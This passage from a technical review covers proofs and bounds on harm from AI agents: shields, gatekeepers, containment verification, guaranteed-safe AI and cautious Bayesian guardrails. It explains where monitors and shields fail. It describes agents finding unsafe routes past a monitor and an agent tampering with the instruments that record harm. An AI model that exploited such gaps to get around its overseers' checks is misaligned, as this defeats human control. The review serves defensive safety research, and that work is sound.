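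The results are also lower bounds on the probability of harm, because LLMChecker does not count the final state as harmful. When the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each step, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, may be left after five steps. For Mistral-7B, it calculated a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards male words. The true probability could be higher by as much as the probability that went to the final state, which may be two-thirds or more. In a smaller, two-token test with Gemma-2B, limiting the tool to nine tokens per step cut the number of states from 9,637 to 499 and lowered the result from 0.005 to 0.004.

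A lower bound can still prove that a model is likely to do something unwanted. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B continued with text very close to the original with probability 0.33, compared with 0.06 for Gemma-2B. Small changes in wording can change the probability a lot, so a result for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or "champ", the probability of male-leaning text was much higher than with "contestant" or "jock".

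### Computing a shield

A shield needs only an MDP of the agent's surroundings, not a model of the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a version that uses probabilistic model checking to keep agents safer while they learn.

The risk of an action is the probability of harm if the agent takes it now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In the state "faulty", pressing on has a risk of 0.2. Rolling back causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to "running", where the lowest possible risk is 1/251, so rolling back has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9/251 \approx 0.1036$. In "running", deploying at once has a risk of $0.1 \times 0.1036 \approx 0.0104$, and deploying in stages has a risk of about 0.0040.

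The usual shield compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state. It blocks an action if $\delta$ times the action's risk is greater than that lowest risk, where $\delta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Pressing on has a risk of 0.2 and the lowest risk is 0.1036, so the shield blocks pressing on when $\delta$ is above $0.1036/0.2 \approx 0.52$. It blocks deploying at once when $\delta$ is above about 0.38.

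| $\delta$ | Blocked actions | Worst case with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| 0.5 | at once | 1/130 ≈ 0.0077 |
| 0.6 | at once, press on | 1/251 ≈ 0.0040 |

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 1% and allows one with a risk of 20%, because it compares actions only within the same state. $\delta$ therefore does not limit the probability of harm. To get such a limit, the user has to remove the blocked actions from the MDP and compute Pmax again, as in the last column.

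An experiment in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this check. An agent managing a device's power had to keep the probability of failure to at most 0.01. Without a shield, the probability was 0.479. A common type of shield, which limits how much risk each action may add, left it unchanged. The shield blocked almost nothing, probably because each action added only a little risk.

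The opposite problem occurs when the agent can avoid all risk by waiting. The lowest risk in "running" is then zero, so a shield that compares ratios blocks both ways of deploying, whatever the value of $\delta$. In the benchmarks that Heck and colleagues used, some policy always had zero risk, so this type of shield allowed no risky actions.

### Shields that keep a bound

A shield that tracks the agent's past actions can forbid less, like the filter that counts uses of a risky action. If the limit on harm in the deployment example is 0.015, such a shield can allow the agent to press on after a staged deployment but not after deploying at once. The worst-case harm is then 1/91, or about 0.011.

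Memory does not solve the problem in general. Heck and colleagues prove that, for some MDPs, no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents that already meet it. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it can do something harmless or something that certainly causes harm, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that causes harm in only one room meets the limit, but an agent that causes harm in both does not. When an agent chooses the harmful action, the shield cannot determine whether that agent meets the limit, because it does not observe what the agent would have done in the other room.

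A shield that guarantees the limit therefore has to interfere with some safe agents. Heck and colleagues' method starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it considers the actions that the shield blocked and allows another one if the worst case over all allowed actions, including the new one, stays within the limit. It must not make these changes during a run. If it did, in the example with two rooms, it would permit the harmful action in whichever room the agent entered, and harm would be certain.

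For the power-management agent, this shield reduced the probability of failure from 0.479 to the limit of 0.010. It allowed 79% of the agent's choices, only slightly more than the strictest shield's 77%. With a limit of 0.2, it allowed 87%. The guarantee holds for any agent, including a language model, but Heck and colleagues assume that the MDP is completely known. The shield must also recognise the current state correctly and have a safe action to substitute.

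Programs that decide whether a language-model agent's action is allowed often rely on detectors that make mistakes. Suppose an email leaks personal data only if two detectors both miss the data, and each detector misses 5% of such data. The probability that both miss it is 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they fail on the same emails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy. These bounds hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. On benchmarks for agents that use tools and command lines, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods. The bounds still depend on the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure.

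### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking dangerous actions does not ensure that an agent finishes its job safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A shield with a guaranteed bound would cover those routes only if its MDP included them.

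In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no system that formally guarantees an agent's safety over a whole task. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature approach, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low certainty, because each of the seven depends on one or two studies in narrow settings. The 65% reduction in unsafe actions that they cite as the benefit of monitoring is ProbGuard's own reported result when it was used to give warnings.

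The strongest proof about a learned agent in this section is MOSAIC's, which covers a small network for seven steps. For language models, Gross and colleagues proved exact results about fixed prompts in toy environments, and ProbGuard produced useful warnings from Markov chains too uncertain to certify. None of these results is a proved upper bound on harm from a language-model agent with memory and access to real tools. A shield could provide such a bound without any knowledge of the agent, but the proof would depend entirely on the model of those tools and what they can affect.

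## How guaranteed-safe AI would use these proofs

A shield for an agent with real tools needs a model of everything those tools can affect. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building such models and using them to decide what AI systems, even very capable ones, may do. Dalrymple and 16 coauthors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined it in a 2024 paper.

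### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one whose world model, safety specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The definition also includes two conditions that no model checker can test. The specification should express society's limits on risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

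The paper's formal version is close to an MDP. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the agent observes. If every set contains a single distribution and the agent observes the whole state, the model is an ordinary MDP. If ranges define the sets, it is an interval MDP. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted set.

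| Guaranteed-safe AI | Probabilistic model checking | Deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | MDP or interval MDP | the PRISM file |
| Safety specification | PCTL formula | `P<=0.02 [F "harm"]` |
| Verifier | model checker, certificate and checker | the values 0.02 and 0.2, and one Bellman update |

Dalrymple and colleagues draw explicitly on model checking. They suggest writing specifications in PCTL or as sets of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities. They want some world models to be sound abstractions of physics, and they propose modelling human behaviour as choices with no probabilities attached.

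Guaranteed-safe AI also requires every specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely. Once an agent has met a requirement to keep the probability of harm below 0.02, it has no reason to lower that probability further, whereas an agent maximising an unlimited reward can always gain by seeking more.

### Levels of assurance

The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

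| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | learned black-box simulator | human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | natural language, interpreted by an AI | standard tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties | randomised tests |
| 4 | sound abstractions of physical laws | logic, with neural networks for human concepts | automated search for failures |
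| 5 | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts that AI writes and people audit | the same search, using internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive safety | inference that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | everything people want | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | sound bound on the probability of failure |
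| 10 | | | the same, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Interval iteration and optimistic value iteration reach level 9, but plain value iteration doesn't, because it can understate harm. A certificate with a million numbers falls short of level 10, but this matters little because, as they note, people need to understand only the program that checks a formal proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

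The other two components of the deployment example rank much lower. Its specification is at level 3, since it covers one limited kind of harm. Its world model would also be at level 3 if experts had audited the numbers. (The paper places hand-made models at level 4 or 5, but its definition of level 4 requires a formal link to physics.) Most systems that engineers verify with PRISM or Storm probably also have a strong verifier but a much weaker specification and world model.

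### One decision, from proposal to fallback

Suppose a company allows an agent to deploy a change only with a proof that the probability of harm is at most 0.01. The company's engineers have measured ranges for the probabilities in the deployment model. Deploying at once leads to "faulty" with probability 0.05 to 0.15. Deploying in stages leads to "faulty" with probability 0.01 to 0.03, back to "running" with probability 0.48, and otherwise to "done". Rolling back causes harm with probability 0.05 to 0.12 and otherwise leads to "running". A program called a gatekeeper stands between the agent and the live system.

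1. **Propose.** The agent submits a plan instead of acting. Its first plan is to deploy at once and roll back if something breaks.
2. **Model.** The gatekeeper combines the plan with the world model and treats every range as a choice that the environment makes.
3. **Prove.** The model checker finds a worst case of 0.0207, so the gatekeeper refuses. The agent proposes staged deployment with rollback instead, which has a worst case of 0.0073. The model checker supplies a certificate with the values 0.008 for "running" and 0.13 for "faulty".
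4. **Check.** A separate program applies one update with the worst probabilities. "Running" becomes $0.48 \times 0.008 + 0.03 \times 0.13 = 0.00774$, and "faulty" becomes $0.88 \times 0.008 + 0.12 = 0.12704$. Neither value rises, so harm has probability at most 0.008.
5. **Act.** The gatekeeper carries out the approved plan and blocks every other command.
6. **Monitor.** If six of the first 50 staged attempts lead to faults, something is probably wrong with the model. Even at the top of the range, six or more faults have a probability of only 0.4%. The gatekeeper then withdraws its approval.
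7. **Fall back.** The old version stays in service and an engineer takes over.

Proposing plans and blocking commands require only ordinary software. Proving and checking also work today for models of moderate size. The verified checker described earlier takes an ordinary MDP as input, but it can handle these ranges if the modeller writes the two ends of each range as separate actions. Monitors also exist, but they detect only departures that affect their measurements.

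The second step is possible today only for narrow systems. Engineers can write a model of a deployment pipeline, but nobody has a model of everything that an agent with a command line and internet access can affect.

Falling back safely depends on the application. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup. Likewise, once the system in the deployment example is "faulty", rolling back carries a risk of up to 12%, and an engineer who takes over then has no safe state to return to.

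### Programs that write the model

Two papers from 2026 address the weakest parts of this sequence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write the world model. When an agent meets an unfamiliar situation, the language model turns the agent's observations into a PRISM program and a formal specification. A model checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises its work, the agent tries out a policy, and the new observations start the next round.

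Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and has learned its model mostly in the main corridor. The model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the data contain no forklifts there. The verifier should therefore treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This requires continually estimating the model's error in each part of the warehouse, and Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and usually assume fixed data or full exploration. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't report a working system.

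Delgrange suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass verification and penalising it for counterexamples. A program that leaves out the forklifts passes more easily than one that includes them, so this reward alone would favour optimistic models. The reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new observations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that plan with a learned model, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

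### Proving that the gate holds

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove something about the step in which the agent acts. They verify the agent framework, the ordinary program that passes a language model's decisions on to its tools. In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no content that may return any action the framework accepts. The proof has two parts:

1. A simplified version of the framework obeys the policy, such as "send data only to approved addresses", for every possible sequence of actions.
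2. Every step of the real framework corresponds to a step of the simplified one, in a way that preserves the policy.

Together these imply that the real framework obeys the policy whatever the AI does. Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs. The pipeline restricted the information the models could see when deriving the safety properties, to keep them from writing a specification that is true by definition.

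This is the every-policy claim again, with a probability of zero. It holds for a much more capable AI without a new proof, because it doesn't depend on the AI's abilities. But it assumes that every external effect passes through the interface in the model. An unnoticed internet connection, as in the incidents Anthropic described, would violate this assumption. Moon and Varshney also exclude bugs in the operating system, and they recommend running the agent in a sandbox as an additional protection.

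The theorem doesn't cover the consequences of permitted actions. A framework can provably allow only approved deployment commands, but one of those commands can still destroy customer data. Containment verification supports the premise that the agent can take only the actions in the model, and the proof about the MDP bounds the harm those actions can cause.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme on these ideas since mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The plan had separate areas for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications.

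ULTIMATE, one of 22 projects ARIA lists on the theory behind the tools, extends probabilistic model checking itself. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool also called ULTIMATE, which verifies several linked models of different types. Its example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Others describe how accurately neural networks recognise whether the person is all right, and how the system chooses between a fast network and a more accurate one. The last model uses these results to determine whether the robot dresses the person quickly or slowly. The calculation represents the networks only by their measured error rates, so nobody has to analyse their internals, but the answer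 depends on those rates holding in the person's home.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began work on applications in April 2025. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes.

The programme then changed direction twice. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities this money was meant to develop would probably appear anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple became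 an adviser.

The second change involved more than technical progress. The applications were supposed to show that access through a gatekeeper is much safer than open access to a general chatbot. ARIA had hypothesised that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that the pace of progress had disproved this. Certificates don't protect people from AI that others run without one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient.

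By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further call offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. ARIA requires these teams to work in eight-week cycles and has a separate team attack each finished system.

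These are mostly proofs about what software can do, closer to containment verification than to a bound on the probability of harm. They have a better record in practice. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. ARIA's own programme has so far reported theory, tools and models of particular industries, but not yet an AI system that operates under a proved bound on harm. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

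### People in the model

An agent's effects usually depend on what people do, and nobody can predict people precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would itself be a general AI. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which lists what a person might do without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to prove the specification for every combination of those behaviours.

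This is sound, but the bound can become useless. Suppose the agent may overwrite the live database if an engineer approves. If the engineer in the model can answer either way, the worst case is that the engineer approves every request and harm is certain. To get a lower bound, the modeller has to restrict the engineer, for example by assuming that engineers approve at most one such request in 1,000, which is again a prediction about people. Even if the answers are independent, an agent that can ask 1,000 times would have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one approval. An agent that learns which requests get approved could do better.

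Nondeterminism works well when the design of the system limits what people can do. If nobody can overwrite the database without first making a tested backup, the engineer's decision hardly matters, and the bound holds even if the engineer is careless or deceived. The method is therefore more useful for a deployment pipeline than for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, whose reactions have no such limits.

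### Defining harm

Harm in general is hard to label in a model, unlike a specific event such as loss of customer data. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Simple proxies for harm tend to fail when a capable system optimises against them.

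The paper offers several ways around this. A narrow system needs only a narrow specification. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding an agent to affect anything outside its task. And it can apply to the whole system instead of each part. For a car, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means for the camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results.

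One example in the paper is an AI for DNA synthesis that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology this requires "wildly past the state of the art", since nobody knows what much of human RNA does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterium with a deliberately minimal genome. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them far more complex.

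Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a proof about a machine and a list, which is much more realistic. But biologists still have to determine whether the list contains everything dangerous. Software has the same limit. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its own folder. But proving that its network requests never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server would require a world model that includes that server and its flaws.

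### Size and usefulness

Even a correct model may be too large to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model built up from physics would be enormous, and suggest assembling it from smaller models of parts. Engineers rarely derive their models from the laws of physics, although supporters of the approach point out that the laws relevant to everyday life are known. Instead, engineers choose approximations for each problem and adjust them to experiments. Someone would also have to measure the current state of the world, because it can't be derived from the laws alone.

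Certificates don't have to list every state. Ammann describes neural certificates, in which a neural network computes a score for each state. As with the scores in the first section, no action may raise the expected score. The network replaces a list that might be infinite, but the checker must prove the condition over whole regions of states at once.

A model that is small and conservative enough to trust may give bounds too high to permit useful work. The certificate above allowed a risk of 0.008 per change, which is enough for only one deployment a year if the company also wants the total yearly risk to be at most 1%. At 100 deployments a day, each would need a bound of about $2.7\times10^{-7}$. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI's actions for short periods, which makes each proof easier but doesn't lower the yearly total. The company can lower that total with better backups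 and fewer dangerous actions. It can make many such changes without a proof, though the proof shows which ones matter most.

A certificate also has to apply to the system actually in use. A customer who reaches an AI over the internet can check the proof but not which program the server is running. Ammann lists this as an open problem and names possible remedies, such as hardware that attests to what it is running and proofs that reveal nothing confidential.

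### Two arguments that good world models are possible

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the scenarios that worry people most, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is their general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model.

This is a good reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict, but causing harm requires much less knowledge than ruling it out. In the deployment example, an attacker who knows only the states "running", "faulty" and "harm" can follow the most dangerous policy. Proving that no policy does worse requires knowing every action in every state that an agent can reach. An attacker can also correct a plan when something unexpected happens, while a proved bound has to account for that event in advance. A dangerous AI might therefore have an accurate model of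 one route to harm and a poor model of everything else. Even a complete model would be of little use to a verifier if it existed only in neural network weights that nobody could read.

Their other argument is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. They write that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. This is right about guarantees, but a system can be safe without one. Training might produce an agent that never tries to overwrite the database, even if nobody can prove it. Methods also differ in how much they assume. Disconnecting an agent from the network relies on a few facts about cables and radios, whereas a bound on the effects of its messages relies on facts about everyone who reads them. The argument is therefore a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it does not show that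 a detailed world model is the best way to state them.

### Finding a proof and finding a true model

In 2024, the labour of writing proofs was one of the main obstacles to guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it, and it largely has. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

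AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker gives immediate, reliable feedback. Dalrymple notes in the ARIA interview that this feedback is hard to cheat, since a proof has to cover all cases, not just a set of tests. A world model has no equivalent checker. If a language model writes a PRISM file that wrongly treats rolling back as harmless, every proof about that file can be correct, and only someone who knows or observes the real system can find the mistake. For rare harms, those observations may take years. AI can help by searching incident reports for missing transitions or designing informative trials, but checking the model still requires evidence from the real system.

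The Singapore Consensus (2025), a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, held that strong assurance for the most advanced systems was not yet possible. Better methods for finding proofs remove only part of the difficulty, but they also make mistakes in the model easier to fix. When a monitor shows that a range was wrong, the gatekeeper can correct the range, search for a new proof and refuse further deployments until it finds one.

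## Proved bounds combined with uncertainty about the model

A gatekeeper that receives a proof that harm has probability at most 0.008 still has to decide how far to trust the model behind the proof. One approach is to consider several models, weight them by the evidence and average their probabilities of harm. Each model starts with a prior weight, which someone chooses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability that the model assigns to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are called the posterior.

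The proved bound is guaranteed only if the premises about the model are true. The averaged estimate does not depend on those premises, but it is what someone with a particular prior and particular data should expect.

A certificate checker can expose a mistake in the proof of a bound, and a single event that is impossible in the model refutes one of the proof's premises. An estimated risk of 0.01 can only be tested over many decisions. If 1,000 decisions each had that estimated risk, about ten should end in harm, and thirty would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. For estimates of $10^{-6}$, the same test would take ten million decisions.

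The proved bound may guarantee nothing if a premise is false. The estimate can be wrong because the prior is bad or because a program computed the posterior badly. Suppose 3,000 trials of an action produce no harm. An analyst who initially treats all probabilities of harm from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets an estimate of 1/3,002, or about 0.0003. Another analyst with the same data gives half the prior weight to harm being impossible and spreads the rest evenly. This analyst gets about $1.1\times10^{-7}$, which is about 3,000 times lower.

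### Adding up the models

The two kinds of number can be combined. Suppose model $i$ has posterior weight $w_i$ and a proved bound $b_i$, and all the bounds concern the same harm over the same period. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_i w_i\, P(\text{harm in model } i) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, b_i.$$

A model without a proved bound gets $b_i = 1$. If each bound covers every policy, the formula holds even for an agent that knows which model is true and acts on that knowledge.

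| Model | Weight | Proved bound | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.9 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0000009 |
| Alternative | 0.09 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.00009 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.0101, and 99% of it comes from the last row. A proof that lowers the first bound from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ reduces the total by less than one part in 10,000. Evidence that moves all but 0.001 of the last row's weight to the main model reduces the total to 0.0011.

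A crude bound that needs few premises can help even more. If tested backups keep the probability of harm below 0.01 whatever else is true, the last row contributes 0.0001 and the total falls to about 0.0002.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the same argument about scientific reports on catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

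Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already extremely low, correcting a flaw will almost always raise it rather than lower it. They also think one in a thousand is optimistic for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals.

A proved bound can be wrong because of a flaw in the background theory, the model or the calculation. A verified certificate checker helps only with flaws in the calculation. A second argument reduces the remaining risk if it is independent of the first, but two proofs about the same model file are not independent.

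### Evidence that separates two models

In the deployment model, an agent that deploys at once and rolls back has a risk of 1/91. In the alternative described earlier, one change in ten is broken and always fails when deployed at once, while the rest always work, and the same agent's risk is 0.1. If the team gives the deployment model a prior weight of 0.99 and the alternative 0.01, the average risk is about 0.012.

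First attempts at new changes fail 10% of the time in both models, so observing a million of them would not change the weights. When a failed change is retried, a second failure is ten times as likely in the broken-change model, and raises that model's weight from 0.01 to 0.09. A third failure raises it to 0.50. A successful retry rules the broken-change model out. A trial changes the weights only if the models give its result different probabilities, and a large data set may contain no such trial.

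### When the true model has no weight

Bayes' rule updates a model's weight by multiplying it, so a model that starts with zero weight keeps it forever. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* illustrates what can happen when the true model has zero weight, using a fair coin and two wrong theories biased in opposite directions. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. When heads are ahead by three, the odds are 729 to 1. Later, tails will be ahead by three, and the posterior will favour the other theory just as strongly. These swings continue however much data arrives. If tails meant harm, the estimated risk would keep moving between about 0.1 and 0.9, while the true risk stayed at 0.5.

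When one of the wrong theories predicts the data better than the others, the posterior concentrates on it. This is a bigger problem for rare harms, because a theory can predict ordinary events well and still omit the dangerous one. Suppose faults really occur in 10% of deployments, and disaster in one in a million. One candidate theory has the correct fault rate but no path to disaster, and a second includes the disaster but has a fault rate of 12%. After 10,000 deployments there has probably been no disaster, and the data on faults typically favour the first theory by a factor of several hundred million. The posterior then gives almost all its probability to the theory in which disaster is impossible.

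The "anything else" row in the table above is a partial remedy, but its weight has to be a judgement. Bayes' rule can update only a hypothesis that gives the data a probability, and "anything else" doesn't give one.

A false model can also give a valid bound if its errors are on the cautious side, which is why a sound abstraction works. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the same point about agents that learn while they act. The paper's guarantee may fail if the real system lies outside the set of models considered, but the agent is still safe if the worst prediction in that set is at least as bad as what really happens.

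### A cautious but plausible theory

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks and suggests instead bounding the risk of each action when the agent proposes it. He and six coauthors develop the mathematics in the oracle paper. It describes a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but adopting the most pessimistic member's estimate never underestimates the risk. Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method ignores pessimists whose theories have become implausible.

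The theorems assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Each theory must also give a probability of harm for every action in question.

The first theorem is for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each theory, multiply its posterior weight by its probability of harm, and pick the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the picked theory's probability of harm is at least the true one. To see why, let the true theory have weight $w^*$ and harm probability $h^*$, and the picked one $w$ and $h$. After enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so

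$$w^* h \;\ge\; w h \;\ge\; w^* h^*,$$

where the second step holds because the picked theory has the largest product. Dividing by $w^*$ gives $h \ge h^*$.

The theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough. It also requires the theories to predict different data, but the two deployment models predict the same data if the team records only first attempts.

The second theorem allows any kind of data, including data that depend on the agent's earlier actions. It relies on the true theory being unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of the inverse of its weight never rises. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory always keeps at least a twentieth of its prior weight.

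The method therefore ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, this bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For the two deployment models, $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.0005 to cover the possibility that the broken-change model is true. With $\alpha = 0.0004$, the methods give these risks for the agent that deploys at once and rolls back:

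| Evidence | Average | Largest product | Cautious maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| One failed retry | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| Two failed retries | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One successful retry | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

If the broken-change model is true, only the cautious maximum is high enough from the start. If the other model is true, the cautious maximum is nine times too high until a retry succeeds.

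Choosing $\alpha$ is harder with a longer list, because nobody knows which theory is true or what prior weight it has. With a million equally weighted theories, $\alpha$ has to be below $5\times10^{-8}$, and at least one of the theories kept will often predict harm.

The cautious maximum also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when an instrument records it. As long as the instrument works, both predict the same data, so the data don't favor either theory, and a low enough $\alpha$ keeps both under consideration. If the first theory counts tampering with the instrument as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

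### The exploding slot machine

The paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each with ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features raise the average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. A reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

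With $\alpha$ near 0, the cautious maximum blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little and the machine often exploded. With intermediate $\alpha$, it performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. For large $\alpha$, the rule usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 0.5. It still overestimated risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms, where overestimates matter least.

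The guarantee is vacuous in this experiment once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/1,024, so a user who raises $\alpha$ to make the agent more useful soon loses it. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1 per turn, because 25 turns at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time. The list of theories always includes the true one, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

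The paper lists six open problems. One is overcaution, because a harmless action may count as harmful under some simple theory, however much data there is. Computing the posterior and finding the most cautious plausible theory both take a lot of computation. A full theory of the world would be too large to use, so the bounds should work with partial explanations. Someone also has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The last problem is approximation error. If a neural network estimates the risk, an agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

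### From an oracle to a disinterested predictor

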